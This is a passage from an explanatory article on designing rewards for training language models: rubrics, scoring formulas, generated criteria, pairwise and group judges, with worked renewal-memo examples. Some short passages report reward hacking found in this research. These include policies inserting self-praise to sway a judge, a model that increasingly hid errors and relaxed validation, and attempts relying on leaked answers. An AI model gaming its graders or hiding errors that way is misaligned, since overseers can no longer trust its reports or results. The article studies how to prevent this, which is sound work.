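The facts and the statute often leave only one or two possible charges. For example, if someone borrows a phone and runs off with it, the choice between theft and fraud depends on what the owner intended when handing it over. Sentencing usually leaves the judge a range, and the recorded term is one judge's choice within it. That probably explains part of the large gap between the model's accuracy on charges and on terms. Facts missing from the description and errors by the model may also contribute. Comparing the model's answers with the record can't separate these causes. A term that another judge would have given counts as wrong, just as an absurd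 one does.

The record also affects how the model learns to search. Yang and colleagues compare attempts at the same case that came closer to the judgment with those that did worse, derive criteria for good search queries from the differences, and make these criteria part of the reward. Some criteria are clearly sensible, such as including the amount of money and any mitigating circumstances in a query about sentencing. But if courts had given one group of defendants unduly long sentences, queries that helped the model predict those sentences would count as better. Testing the criteria on further cases wouldn't reveal the problem, because the same courts decided those cases. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such predictions can inherit errors and social biases from the data, and intend the system only for research.

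The recorded judgment is the right answer key for a defence lawyer who wants to know what a court will probably do, but not for a judge who wants to know what sentence would be just. Likewise, a model trained to match past renewals at the company would learn to predict what the company's managers offer, and the record can't show whether a different offer would have earned more.

### Making room for other good answers

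The most direct remedy is to collect several references. If a fifth of competent managers would call the hospital first, a single reference has an 80% chance of missing that strategy. The chance that every reference misses it falls to about 33% (0.8⁵) with five independent references and about 11% with ten. The managers have to work separately, because if they discuss the case beforehand they may all give the same opinion. The grader should also score a memo against the reference it matches most closely, since averaging its resemblance to all five will favour a compromise that none of the managers recommended.

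There is little direct evidence on how much it helps to add a different strategy to the reference solution. Zhou, Liu and colleagues added equivalent correct answers to a set of mathematics problems and saw only slight gains, but these were different ways of writing the same answer, which is a much smaller change.

Even ten references won't cover everything, so the builder also has to decide which features of a reference are necessary. For the account manager's memo, the result might look like this:

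| Feature of the reference | Must a sound memo share it? | What the grader should check |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the current price as $200,000 | Yes | The price agrees with the contract |
| Blames the March failures for the complaint | Yes, if the support tickets show it | The stated cause has support in the file |
| Says nothing about other customers' terms | Yes | The memo reveals no confidential prices |
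| Recommends a 10% discount | No | The offer is within the manager's authority and makes financial sense |
| Puts the offer in the second paragraph | No | Nothing |

To test this division, a second expert can do the task without seeing the reference, and the builder can then apply the criteria to her memo. If the memo fails a criterion but other experts still consider it sound, the criterion probably describes the first manager's habits.

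*NOVER* reports a small test of replacing references with requirements. When researchers withheld the reference stories and trained the model on criteria for a good social story, its score rose from 50.8% to 64.4%, and human readers preferred the new stories on every criterion. But the ordinary instruction-trained version of the same model scored 67.7% without any of this training, which makes the gain less impressive.

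When the answer is a number, the grader can accept a range. For the court cases, it could accept any prison term that the sentencing guidelines allow for the charge and circumstances. For the renewal, a range of discounts would be too narrow, because it would exclude a memo that promises a repair instead of a discount. A range of expected revenue would cover both kinds of memo. On the account manager's estimates, the expected revenue is $144,000 with a 10% discount and $142,500 with a 25% discount. If she also thinks the repair has a 75% chance of keeping the customer at full price, its expected revenue is $150,000. A grader that accepts anything above $140,000 would pass all three, but someone still has to estimate each option's chance of keeping the customer.

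The grader doesn't need the reference to calculate a recommendation's expected revenue, or to check whether the memo breaks a house rule or promises a repair date that the engineers can't meet. All eight sound memos pass these checks, so every advantage is zero and training leaves the policy as likely to recommend a call as before.

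## How does a rubric turn expert judgement into a reward?

An experienced account manager can usually tell which of several sound memos is best, but she can't read the thousands that a model writes during training. A rubric records part of her standard as a list of criteria that a grader can apply without her. The idea comes from education. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys the use of rubrics with language models and sorts them by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric gives one overall mark, an analytic rubric gives a mark for each dimension, such as evidence or tone, and an atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no questions. Researchers who train models with rubrics mostly use yes-or-no questions and combine the answers into a weighted score.

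### Scoring a short rubric

Suppose the account manager names two things she wants in a renewal memo and one that she doesn't:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Gives the service failures in March as the reason for the complaint | +5 |
| Compares the expected revenue of at least two offers | +3 |
| Reveals another customer's terms | −4 |

A model judge reads the memo and decides whether each statement is true of it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn such decisions into a score with the formula

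R = (Σ₊ wg + Σ₋ |w|(1 − g)) / Σ |w|.

Here w is a criterion's weight, and g is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it isn't. The first sum covers the positive weights and the second covers the negative ones, so a memo earns points for having good features and for avoiding faults. A memo that gives the right cause, compares no offers and reveals nothing scores (5 + 0 + 4)/12 = 9/12. An empty answer also reveals nothing, so it scores 4/12.

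Giving a third of the marks for an empty page looks like a mistake. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, use a formula that avoids it by subtracting points for faults and dividing by the positive weights alone:

R = Σ wg / Σ₊ w.

The empty answer now scores 0, and the memo that scored 9/12 scores 5/8. But the choice makes little difference to training, as a group of four attempts shows:

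| Attempt | Score out of 12 | Advantage | Score out of 8 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right cause, no comparison | 0.75 | +0.06 | 0.63 | +0.09 |
| Right cause and a comparison | 1 | +0.31 | 1 | +0.47 |
| Right cause and a comparison, but reveals another customer's terms | 0.67 | −0.02 | 0.50 | −0.03 |
| Empty answer | 0.33 | −0.35 | 0 | −0.53 |

Every advantage under the second formula is 1.5 times the advantage under the first, so the update is larger but has the same direction. The original form of GRPO removes this difference in size by dividing by the standard deviation. The empty answer's score of 4/12 matters only when someone uses the raw score, for example to select answers that score above a threshold.

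The third attempt is a more serious problem. It breaches another customer's confidentiality, but the trainer barely discourages it because the eight points it earns for good features nearly offset the breach.

Few managers could explain why a criterion deserves a weight of 5 and not 4. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) describes how to infer weights from choices between outputs. If the manager prefers a memo that finds the cause but compares nothing to one that compares offers but misses the cause, finding the cause must have a larger weight than comparing offers. Each further choice rules out more weights. The researchers tried this with one to eight choices from each of 80 evaluators. That number of choices narrows the range of possible weights but doesn't determine a single set, so a builder should check whether the ranking of memos changes within that range.

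The wording of a criterion also affects how accurately a grader applies it. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the grader used in training credited a criterion that three stronger models all rejected. In 32.9% of them, the criterion required two things and the response supplied only one. "Gives the right cause and proposes a repair date" can cause this error, so it is better to split it into two criteria that share the original weight. Without that limit, splitting the cause into three criteria worth 5 points each (the month, the number of failures and the service affected) would make it count for 15 points, even though the manager cares about it no more than before.

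### Bonuses, gates and vetoes

Sometimes work that is nearly complete is of little use. A contract with nine correct clauses and one that voids it is an example. A builder can then add a completion bonus:

R = (c + wa)/(1 + w).

In this formula, c is the share of criteria that the attempt meets, a is 1 if it meets all of them and 0 otherwise, and w is the size of the bonus. With w = 0.5, an attempt that meets nine criteria out of ten scores 0.9/1.5 = 0.60, and one that meets all ten scores 1. Meeting the last remaining criterion therefore adds 0.40, while meeting each of the others adds about 0.07. This is risky if one of the ten describes how the expert happened to do the task, because an excellent memo that fails to meet only that criterion would lose 0.40.

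A gate is stricter because it withholds all the points for other criteria until the attempt meets an essential one. A veto sets the score to zero when the attempt contains a particular fault. If revealing another customer's terms triggered a veto, the third attempt in the table would score 0, and its advantage under the first formula would fall from −0.02 to −0.52.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use both devices for questions about images. They label each criterion essential or additional, and each one earns a score s between 0 and 1. The reward is

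R = m₁ × m₂ × Σ ws.

The gate m₁ is 0 if the response gets less than half credit on any essential criterion, or only partial credit on two or more of them. The veto m₂ is 0 if the response repeats itself in a loop or mixes languages. Otherwise, each is 1. For criteria with a definite answer, a model extracts the relevant value from the response without seeing the correct one, and a program compares the two. This method would suit the current price in the renewal memo. Averaged over 15 tests, models trained this way scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than models trained only on checks of the final answer. The two training methods differed in several ways, so we can't tell from the gain how much the gates contributed.

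Gates can also prevent learning. If the policy rarely meets an essential criterion, every memo in many groups will score zero, so the policy will learn nothing from them, however much the memos differ in other ways. The builder could start by giving the criterion an ordinary weight, then make it a gate once the policy meets it fairly often.

Adding penalties to a rubric does not always help. In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained one model with only positive criteria and another with penalties as well. The model trained without penalties scored 66.2 on HealthBench, a test of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and the model trained with them scored 63.2. They attribute the lower score to the grader, which was less accurate at recognising faults than good features. For the renewal memo, this is a reason to detect serious faults with a program where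 possible. A search for other customers' names and prices would catch most leaks more reliably than a model judge asked whether the memo is discreet.

### One mark per criterion, or one for the whole

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a formula or the judge should combine the criteria. They assembled about 20,000 questions each in medicine and science, and had language models write a rubric for each question from a reference answer. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

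In one published example, a patient weighing 65 kg has dangerously acidic blood, and the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is to give only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous. The rubric's essential criteria include applying the formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents. Its important criteria include using the patient's data accurately and explaining why the first dose is only partial.

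The researchers compared two ways of scoring. In explicit aggregation, the judge decides separately whether the answer meets each criterion, and a program computes the weighted average. The weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, which are worded so that an answer earns the points by avoiding the pitfall. In implicit aggregation, the judge sees all the criteria and their labels at once and gives the whole answer a score from 1 to 10.

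In the bicarbonate question, an answer that uses the patient's data correctly, applies the formula and recommends the full 780 at once could harm the patient if followed. Under explicit aggregation, it would still earn at least 1.7 of the 5.3 available points, a score of 0.32. A judge that marks the whole answer can give it the lowest mark, but nobody can then trace a low mark to a particular criterion.

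Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, using 16 attempts per question. Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. Compared with training on a judge's 1-to-10 mark without a rubric, it produced relative gains of up to 31% in the HealthBench score and up to 7% in accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. The GPQA gain is a few percentage points at most, but it is useful evidence because the test has fixed answers, so learning to satisfy rubrics doesn't in itself raise the score. The advantage over a judge that compared answers with the reference was small but consistent. One generic list of criteria for every question did worse than rubrics written for each question.

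The weights mattered little. In a smaller experiment on HealthBench, the model scored 37.2% with the full rubrics and 38.8% when the researchers removed the importance labels. Removing the pitfalls did not change the score, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. A builder with limited expert time should therefore probably use it to find the right criteria before arguing about their weights. This applies less to a memo advising on a renewal, where one fault can outweigh everything else.

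Using a rubric can also make grading more work. If the judge rereads the answer for each criterion, grading 16 attempts at a question against an average of 7.5 criteria takes about 120 readings, compared with 16 for a single overall mark.

### Who should write the criteria?

In another experiment, Gunjal and colleagues changed only where the grading standard came from:

| Basis of the reward | HealthBench score |
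|---|---|
| Judge's overall mark, no rubric or reference | 23.9% |
| Judge's comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Generated rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Generated rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The generated rubrics did as well as the physicians' when the model that wrote them was given a good reference answer, and worse when it wasn't. So expertise still seems to matter, but it can come from the reference answer instead of the rubric.

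Rezaei and colleagues got a result more favourable to human-written rubrics. They trained a similar model once on human-written rubrics and once on rubrics generated by OpenAI's o3-mini for the same questions. The human rubrics gave better results on seven of nine measures. On AlpacaEval, which uses a model to compare answers to everyday requests, the win rate was 46.4% with human rubrics and 39.5% with generated ones. Some of the other measures also graded answers with human rubrics, which may have favoured the model trained on them, but that can't explain the AlpacaEval result.

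*RubricHub* describes a way to generate rubrics without experts writing any of the criteria. Several models each write criteria after reading the question and a sample answer, which keeps the criteria from becoming too generic. A further step merges their lists and removes duplicates. The last step examines two of the highest-scoring answers for what makes an excellent answer exceptional, and adds criteria for it. Without that step, strong models would all get nearly full marks and stop learning. Li and colleagues produced about 110,000 rubrics this way, with more than 30 criteria on average for medicine and for writing.

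The researchers compared the two collections by rewriting the rubrics for the *Rubrics as Rewards* questions with their own method and training the same 14-billion-parameter model on each version. The model scored 47.7 on HealthBench with the original rubrics and 62.1 with the new ones. In a separate test, each step of the method helped a little, raising the score from 60.9 with rubrics from a single model to 66.2 with the full method. These results show that elaborate generation beats simple generation, but they don't show that it matches experts, because both sets of rubrics came from language models. The subject was also medicine, which is well covered in those models' training data.

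The hospital's renewal is different because few published texts describe how this company treats its customers. A model could generate sensible criteria about revenue and tone. If it searched the old emails, it might also find the sales director's rule about speaking to a customer first. But it couldn't find a rule that the account managers follow and have never written down.

### Stretching a hundred expert judgements

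Experts don't have to write a rubric for every task. Bansal, Amer and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard asked experts to judge about 100 examples and reused the experts' reasons throughout training (*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, 2026). The task was to reword a user's question so that a search system would find better documents.

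The experts marked each rewording 0, 1 or 2, depending on whether the documents it found answered the question, and explained why. Their explanations kept returning to four qualities, which became the criteria. A frozen model judge scores each from 0 to 2, and the rubric score is the weighted sum of s/2:

| Criterion | Weight | Example score s | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the meaning of the question | 0.35 | 2 | 0.350 |
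| Keeps the important names and figures | 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Makes the question more specific | 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Is a clean, well-formed query | 0.15 | 2 | 0.150 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.750 |

Before training, the researchers checked the judge's scores against expert marks that they had held back. The final reward combines the rubric score with an automatic measure of how many useful passages the search found and how high they ranked:

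R = a × R(search) + (1 − a) × R(rubric),

where they tried values of 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55 for a. Training then used 79,000 questions with eight rewordings each, so about 100 expert judgements helped score roughly 632,000 attempts.

Bansal and colleagues call this a dense reward because it can separate attempts that a pass-or-fail check scores the same. With a pass-or-fail reward, only 6.5% of groups contained any difference in score. The automatic search measure raised this to 41.4%, and adding the rubric raised it to at most 44.6%. The rubric mattered more for what the model learned. After pass-or-fail training, the search found an answer in its first three results for 68.0% of questions, compared with 71.9% after training on the search measure and 74.0% with the rubric added. Leaving the user's question unchanged also gave 71.9%, so the whole method improved on that baseline by about two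 percentage points.

The results varied little with a, which suggests the gain didn't depend on careful tuning. But the researchers tested the method on Natural Questions, a public set of general-knowledge questions, not on financial work. They also didn't compare the experts' rubric with one that a model wrote alone, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the experts.

For renewals, an account manager could mark a hundred old memos in a few days and explain each mark. The criteria drawn from those explanations would have to be general, such as "the offer addresses the customer's actual complaint", and the judge would need the customer's file to apply them. They would cover common mistakes without taking much of the account manager's time, but they might miss whatever makes one customer unusual, such as the hospital's importance to a larger bid.

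### Revising the rubric during training

A rubric that works well at the start of training can stop working as the policy changes. Once every memo gives the right cause, that criterion no longer separates good attempts from bad ones. The policy may also develop faults that nobody anticipated. Rezaei and colleagues mention models that praise themselves with lines such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which can persuade a judge that the advice is relevant. The judge can also miss new strengths that no criterion covers.

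Their method, OnlineRubrics, adds criteria as training goes on. At each step and for each question:

1. The current policy and an older version of it each write several answers.
2. A separate model compares eight pairs of answers, one from each version, and lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover.
3. It turns the useful differences into weighted criteria and merges duplicates, which leaves about eight.
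4. The grader scores the current answers on the old and new criteria together, and the trainer updates the policy.

If the policy started to end its memos with "This recommendation reflects a thorough review", comparing a new memo with an older one would reveal the habit, and the extra model could add a criterion against it. Comparing pairs worked better than looking for new criteria in single answers. Starting from human rubrics, OnlineRubrics raised the win rate on AlpacaEval from 46.4% to 55.0%, while the single-answer version reached 48.1%. Much of that gain may come from longer answers, though, since the length-corrected win rate rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%. Before any of this training, the model's length-corrected win rate was 28.2%.

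Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. If true quality is a weighted sum and the rubric leaves some criteria out, the error in the direction of the update is at most

√(E‖∇ log π‖²) × Σ |w| over the missing criteria.

The square root in the limit measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters. The rest of the limit is the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric, so finding one heavily weighted criterion lowers the limit more than finding several trivial ones. The result doesn't help if the model proposes criteria that reward faults.

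RLER, the method used to train the research model DR Tulu, also adds criteria drawn from the policy's current answers. *RubricHub* reports a HealthBench score of 50.2 for the 8-billion-parameter DR Tulu, but that score reflects all of the model's training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of changing the rubric.

Another approach keeps the criteria but introduces them one at a time. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) begin with one criterion and add another every 100 training steps. The newest gets half the total weight and the older ones share the other half equally, so with five criteria the newest has a weight of 0.5 and the others 0.125 each. For each criterion, a frozen copy of the original model compares every attempt with the others in its group, and the attempt's score is the share of comparisons it wins. Adding criteria keeps giving the policy something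 new to learn, and the weight on the older ones discourages it from forgetting them.

In creative writing, people preferred the trained model's work to the original model's 70.5% of the time. On HealthBench, the trained model improved on the original by 14.6%. Training with a fixed rubric levelled off within a few hundred steps, while the curriculum kept improving the model past 1,000 steps. These results don't show how much of the advantage over fixed rubrics came from the curriculum, because the researchers also replaced absolute marks with comparisons. Someone also has to write the list of criteria in advance, so the curriculum can't add one for a fault that nobody foresaw.

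In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) go further and revise the whole scoring system. They point out that a good criterion can fail because of how the system scores it. If the policy starts inventing statistics, for example, a new criterion about evidence may lower a continuous score only slightly, whereas a deduction for each invented figure would discourage the habit. But deductions can be too harsh, too few answers may pass a checklist, and continuous scores tend to bunch near the top.

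EvoRS stores the criteria, the scoring methods and the rules for combining them as a small program. Every five training steps, an AI agent examines recent answers and their scores, looks for a weakness and proposes several revisions. The system then scores the same stored answers with the current program and each revision. It adopts the revision that best corrects the faulty scores while preserving sound ones and still distinguishing between good answers. If none helps, it keeps the current program. The final models scored 2.107 points higher than the starting model on a writing test and 4.767 points higher on a role-playing test. According to all three model judges, they also did better than models trained with fixed rubrics or with RLER.

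Replaying old answers is a sensible safeguard, because it shows what a revision would change before the policy learns from it. But an AI agent makes the revisions and models do the scoring, so after many rounds the standard could drift from what the experts wanted. A company could have the account manager approve new criteria before they take effect, and test every version of the rubric against a set of memos she has marked. These checks would slow training considerably if revisions came every five steps.

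### Can a list of parts capture the whole?

A memo can meet the criteria of giving the right cause, comparing two offers and revealing nothing confidential, and still be bad advice. Its recommendation may not follow from its own figures, or the one point the sales director needs may be hard to find among six she doesn't. A two-sentence memo that tells her to ring the hospital before noon, and why, might be the best of the group and still fail half the criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar mismatch in practice, where judges with a rubric preferred their trained model's answers, while judges without one preferred the original model's.

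Part of the weakness comes from adding up the scores, because a weighted sum assumes that a criterion is worth the same whatever else the memo contains. Suppose the director prefers a confident memo to a cautious one when both cite evidence, but prefers the cautious one when neither does. No fixed weight for confidence fits both choices. The method in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* can detect such cases, because no set of weights fits the director's choices.

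Builders can fix some of these failures by writing criteria about how the parts relate, such as "the recommendation follows from the revenue figures" or "the confidence matches the evidence". Gates help when one part is worthless without another. Implicit aggregation lets the judge consider everything together, and its better results in *Rubrics as Rewards* are some evidence that this helps.

Another option is to use fewer, broader criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) merges rubrics of 20 to 30 small items into two to five broad dimensions, to make it harder for a policy to collect points by mentioning one item after another. This loses some of the consistency of atomic criteria, since two judges are more likely to agree on whether a memo mentions March than on whether its reasoning is sound.

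The objection is therefore strong against adding up small items, but weaker against rubrics in general. Every repair to the rubric also leaves more to the language model that applies it. A criterion such as "the advice suits this customer" can catch a memo whose parts are correct but which makes no sense as a whole. But the rubric no longer defines what suits a hospital that is angry about three failures in March, so the reward depends on how the language model judges this instead of how the account manager would.

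## How can outputs be scored by comparing them?

A judge that scores renewal memos out of 10 has to apply the same standard to thousands of memos about different customers. Comparing two memos about the same customer is often easier. If one promises a repair by a fixed date and the other promises it "soon", the judge can prefer the first without scoring either one. GDPval's expert graders also compare outputs instead of scoring them.

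Separate marks also tend to bunch together within a group, as *RankBuffer* (2026) points out, so noise in the marking can decide the advantages. GRPO uses only the differences within a group, so it needs the attempts in the right order rather than absolute marks. *GRRM* (2026), a paper on machine translation, notes that a judge pushes training in the wrong direction when it ranks a worse attempt above a better one.

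The drawback of comparison is that it ranks outputs even when all of them are bad. Suppose all four memos in a group reveal another customer's terms. A grader with a veto would score them all 0, and the policy would learn nothing from them. A ranking still puts one on top, so the trainer reinforces a memo that leaks the terms. Four equally good memos cause a similar problem, because a strict ranking has to put one last. Comparison therefore works best alongside fixed checks that catch unacceptable outputs.

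### Turning wins into rewards

The simplest reward is the win rate within the group, which Motwani and colleagues used for each criterion in their curriculum. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (2026) describes a version for generated images, called Pref-GRPO. With four renewal memos there are six pairs, and the result might be:

| Recommendation | Wins | Win rate | Advantage |
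|---|---|---|---|
| Repair by a fixed date | 3 of 3 | 1 | +0.50 |
| Telephone call before any offer | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | +0.17 |
| 10% discount | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| 25% discount | 0 of 3 | 0 | −0.50 |

Judges are not always this consistent. A judge might prefer the repair to the call, the call to the 10% discount, and the 10% discount to the repair. If all three beat the 25% discount, each has a win rate of 0.67 and an advantage of +0.17. The policy then learns only to avoid the 25% discount, which is reasonable when the judge can't rank the other three.

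Another option is to learn a score from many past comparisons. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, which gives each output a strength s and sets the chance that output i beats output j at

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ)).

A lead of 1 in strength means winning 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 means winning 88%. According to *IRPM* (2026), developers commonly use this model to train reward models on people's choices. The trainer adjusts the reward model until its scores predict those choices, and the reward model can then score a memo alone. But adding 10 to every strength changes none of the probabilities, so no particular score marks a memo as acceptable. Strengths also can't represent the circular preferences above, because no three numbers can each be larger than the next with the last also larger than the first.

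Comparing outputs during training gets expensive as groups grow. G attempts form G(G − 1)/2 pairs, and judging each pair in both orders doubles the cost. Comparing every attempt with one reference takes only G − 1 judgements:

| Attempts in the group | Every pair | Every pair in both orders | One reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 12 | 3 |
| 8 | 28 | 56 | 7 |
| 16 | 120 | 240 | 15 |

*RankBuffer* saves calls by keeping old answers. For each question it stores a few earlier answers in order of quality, four to begin with. The judge decides where each new attempt belongs among them, and ranks attempts against each other only if they land in the same gap. New answers join the stored set as the policy improves. This took about nine judge calls per group of eight, compared with 28 for every pair. The finished order becomes a reward through

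r = −1 + 2q/(G − 1),

where q is the number of attempts ranked below this one. For the four memos, the rewards are +1, +0.33, −0.33 and −1.

An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way averaged 57.27 on four benchmarks, 3.83 points more than with the best method that scored each attempt separately. The average fell to 54.34 when attempts in the same gap were left tied, so breaking those ties seems to help. The same judge model was used in training and in the tests, so some of the gain may reflect its preferences. The reward also doesn't use the rough absolute scale that the stored answers provide. The best of eight attempts gets +1 whether it is better than every stored answer or worse than all of them.

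### A pairwise judge for writing

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, trained a judge model to compare two responses and then used it to train a writing model. The judge reads a request and two responses, writes down principles that suit the request, criticises both responses and gives each a score from 0 to 10. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning on about 10,000 pairs of responses with known preferences. The judge received a reward of 1 for scoring the preferred response at least two points higher, a smaller reward for scoring it higher by less than that, and −1 for scoring it lower.

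To train the writer, the system picks one of the policy's own attempts at random as a temporary reference. Every attempt that beats the reference gets an advantage of +1, and every other attempt gets −1. In the renewal example, if the reference is the memo recommending a call, only the repair memo gets +1. If the reference is the 25% discount memo, the other three all get +1. A single draw is a crude measure of quality, but better memos get +1 more often over many draws. The system discards lopsided groups, such as those where 13 or more of 16 attempts get the same result.

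Jia and colleagues found that when a good answer from an earlier round served as the reference, the policy soon surpassed it. *RRC* (2026) describes a reward equal to the probability the judge assigns to the attempt beating a reference, which distinguishes a narrow win from a clear one.

The researchers started with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that had no prior training in following instructions. They compared their method with GRPO using a conventional reward model, which gives each text a separate mark:

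| | Before training | Separate marks | Pairwise judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own writing test | 1.23 | 2.83 | 3.84 |
| WritingBench, a public benchmark | 6.89 | 8.87 | 8.29 |
| Average length of response | – | 1,872 | 1,292 |
| Average length of self-justification | – | 417 | 58 |

The model trained on separate marks had begun to produce gibberish, yet it got the highest score on WritingBench. The company's own test is more believable here, although a reward model graded that too. People compared two versions of a stronger writing model on 166 requests. They preferred the one trained with the pairwise judge 28 times and the one trained on separate marks 18 times, and rated the other 120 equal. Chance could easily produce a difference that small.

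Oddly, the pairwise judge was the less accurate grader. On pairs of creative and workplace texts, it picked the preferred one 57.5% of the time, compared with 64.7% for the conventional reward model, which had far more training data. Perhaps its mistakes were harder for the policy to exploit. The experiment can't confirm this because the researchers changed both the grader and the update rule.

### Criteria written for each pair

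A fixed rubric may not cover the difference that matters between two memos. In the last section, comparisons supplied new criteria for a rubric, which was then used to score each answer separately. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead has the judge write new criteria for every pair and use them only for that comparison.

The judge first lists the important differences between two responses. It then writes weighted criteria about those differences and gives each a verdict v from −2, if the first response is much worse, to +2, if it is much better. A program combines the verdicts:

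s = Σ wv / Σ w.

Suppose the judge compares the memo recommending a call with the one recommending a 10% discount:

| Criterion | Weight w | Verdict v for the call | wv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with the cause of the complaint | 5 | +2 | +10 |
| Gives the director a revenue estimate | 3 | −1 | −3 |
| Follows the rule about speaking to the customer first | 2 | +1 | +2 |
| Total | 10 | | +9 |

The call wins with s = 0.9. In training, the judge compares each attempt with one reference from the same group, as in *Writing-Zero*. The reward also includes fixed checks, such as a word limit, to restore part of the absolute standard that comparison loses. Each check adds a set amount if the attempt passes and subtracts the same amount if it fails.

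The judge uses a written guide that covers how to choose criteria and which failures it must not excuse. The researchers improved this guide without training the judge. They tried edits and kept those that brought the judge's choices closer to people's on about 2,000 pairs. A sales director could change the guide herself, which she couldn't do with a trained reward model.

Removing parts of the method shows what each contributes. The figures are rates of agreement with the preferred answers in two collections, RewardBench v2 and a set of Chinese conversations whose users had voted for the better response:

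| Version | RewardBench v2 | Chinese conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 90.7% | 82.3% |
| Judge sees both responses but doesn't list differences first | 88.9% | 80.6% |
| Judge writes criteria from the question alone | 86.2% | 75.5% |
| Judge marks each response separately | 86.1% | 76.2% |

This is good evidence that comparison itself helps, because the judge model is the same throughout. The evidence from training is weaker. A model trained with a conventional reward model averaged 68.4 on five benchmarks, compared with 69.4 when trained on separate marks from the new system and 71.3 when trained on comparisons. Nearly three-quarters of the 2.9-point gain came from one benchmark, JudgeMark-v2, where the score rose from 43.8 to 54.4. The researchers tested only one policy model. Scoring also used a lot of compute, as the judge occupied 128 graphics processors and took 45% of each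 training step, compared with 33% for generating the attempts.

A judge that writes the criteria after reading both responses may already favour one and choose criteria that justify that preference. Jia and colleagues concede that listing the differences first reduces this risk but does not remove it.

### Comparing a whole group of attempts

Showing a judge more than two attempts at once can also help it score them. Xiaomi does this in two ways when training *MiMo-V2.6* on code, where tests show which patches work but not which are well written.

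Before training, an agent studies several attempts at some of the tasks that the model usually passes, then writes criteria for the finished patch and for how the model worked. The criteria can include a useful habit that appears in only one attempt, such as checking an edge case, or a requirement that every attempt missed. They have to follow from the task, so a new settings file doesn't become a requirement just because one successful patch added it. This avoids the main fault of grading by resemblance to a single reference.

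In training, a grader scores each attempt alone using these criteria:

R = test result × solution score × behaviour score.

A patch that passes the tests and scores 0.9 and 0.8 gets 0.72. A patch that fails gets 0, however tidy it is.

For the remaining coding tasks, the comparison takes place during training, in groups where some attempts pass and others fail. An agent examines all the attempts in one workspace and can run further tests. It ranks the passing patches by their approach, how precisely they carry it out, whether they make unnecessary changes or cause side effects, and how well they fit the project's conventions. If an attempt relied on a leaked answer, its score becomes 0 before anything else happens.

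The ranking gives each passing patch a quality factor f between 0 and 1. The system multiplies the patch's advantage A by f, then by a common factor λ that restores the total positive advantage:

λ = Σ A / Σ fA, with both sums over the passing patches.

Suppose two patches pass and two fail, and one passing patch is clumsy. Then λ = (0.5 + 0.5)/(0.5 + 0.25) = 1.33:

| Attempt | Test score | Advantage A | Quality factor f | New advantage λfA |
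|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful patch | 1 | +0.5 | 1 | +0.67 |
| Clumsy patch | 1 | +0.5 | 0.5 | +0.33 |
| Failed patch | 0 | −0.5 | – | −0.5 |
| Failed patch | 0 | −0.5 | – | −0.5 |

Without λ, the positive advantages would add up to 0.75 and the negative ones to −1. Xiaomi uses λ to restore the balance because too much negative pressure can make the policy's output increasingly random. It also caps λ so that no patch gets an extreme advantage, then subtracts the group's mean from each advantage. If the cap were 1.2 (an invented figure), the passing patches would get +0.60 and +0.30 after scaling, and the final advantages would be +0.625, +0.325, −0.475 and −0.475.

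Xiaomi tested redistribution by training the smaller version of MiMo on code alone, with and without the method. Without redistribution, attempts quickly became longer, more of them hit the length limit, and improvement in the pass rate faltered. With it, the pass rate kept improving through step 52 and the number of turns per attempt stayed roughly stable. Separate audits found that the model trained without redistribution increasingly hid errors, relaxed validation and added code for situations that might never arise. The model trained with it tended to write smaller patches that were easier to maintain. These are some of the qualities that METR's maintainers looked for and the tests missed.

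Xiaomi's comparison covers only code, where tests first separate working patches from broken ones. In the renewal case, fixed checks could reject memos that reveal confidential terms, and a judge could redistribute the advantage among those that pass. But if every memo passes, the judge has no advantage to redistribute. The builder would then need criteria that score each memo, or a ranking that sets the reward directly.

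### When the policy is its own judge

The policy can judge its own outputs. Moonshot AI did this with its Kimi K2 model in 2025. The model answers a request several times, then compares the answers in pairs, using general principles, rules against known ways of gaming the judge, and criteria written by people. Lu, Wang and colleagues similarly train one model as both "player" and "referee". Using one model for both roles removes the need for a separate reward model, and the judge can improve along with the policy.

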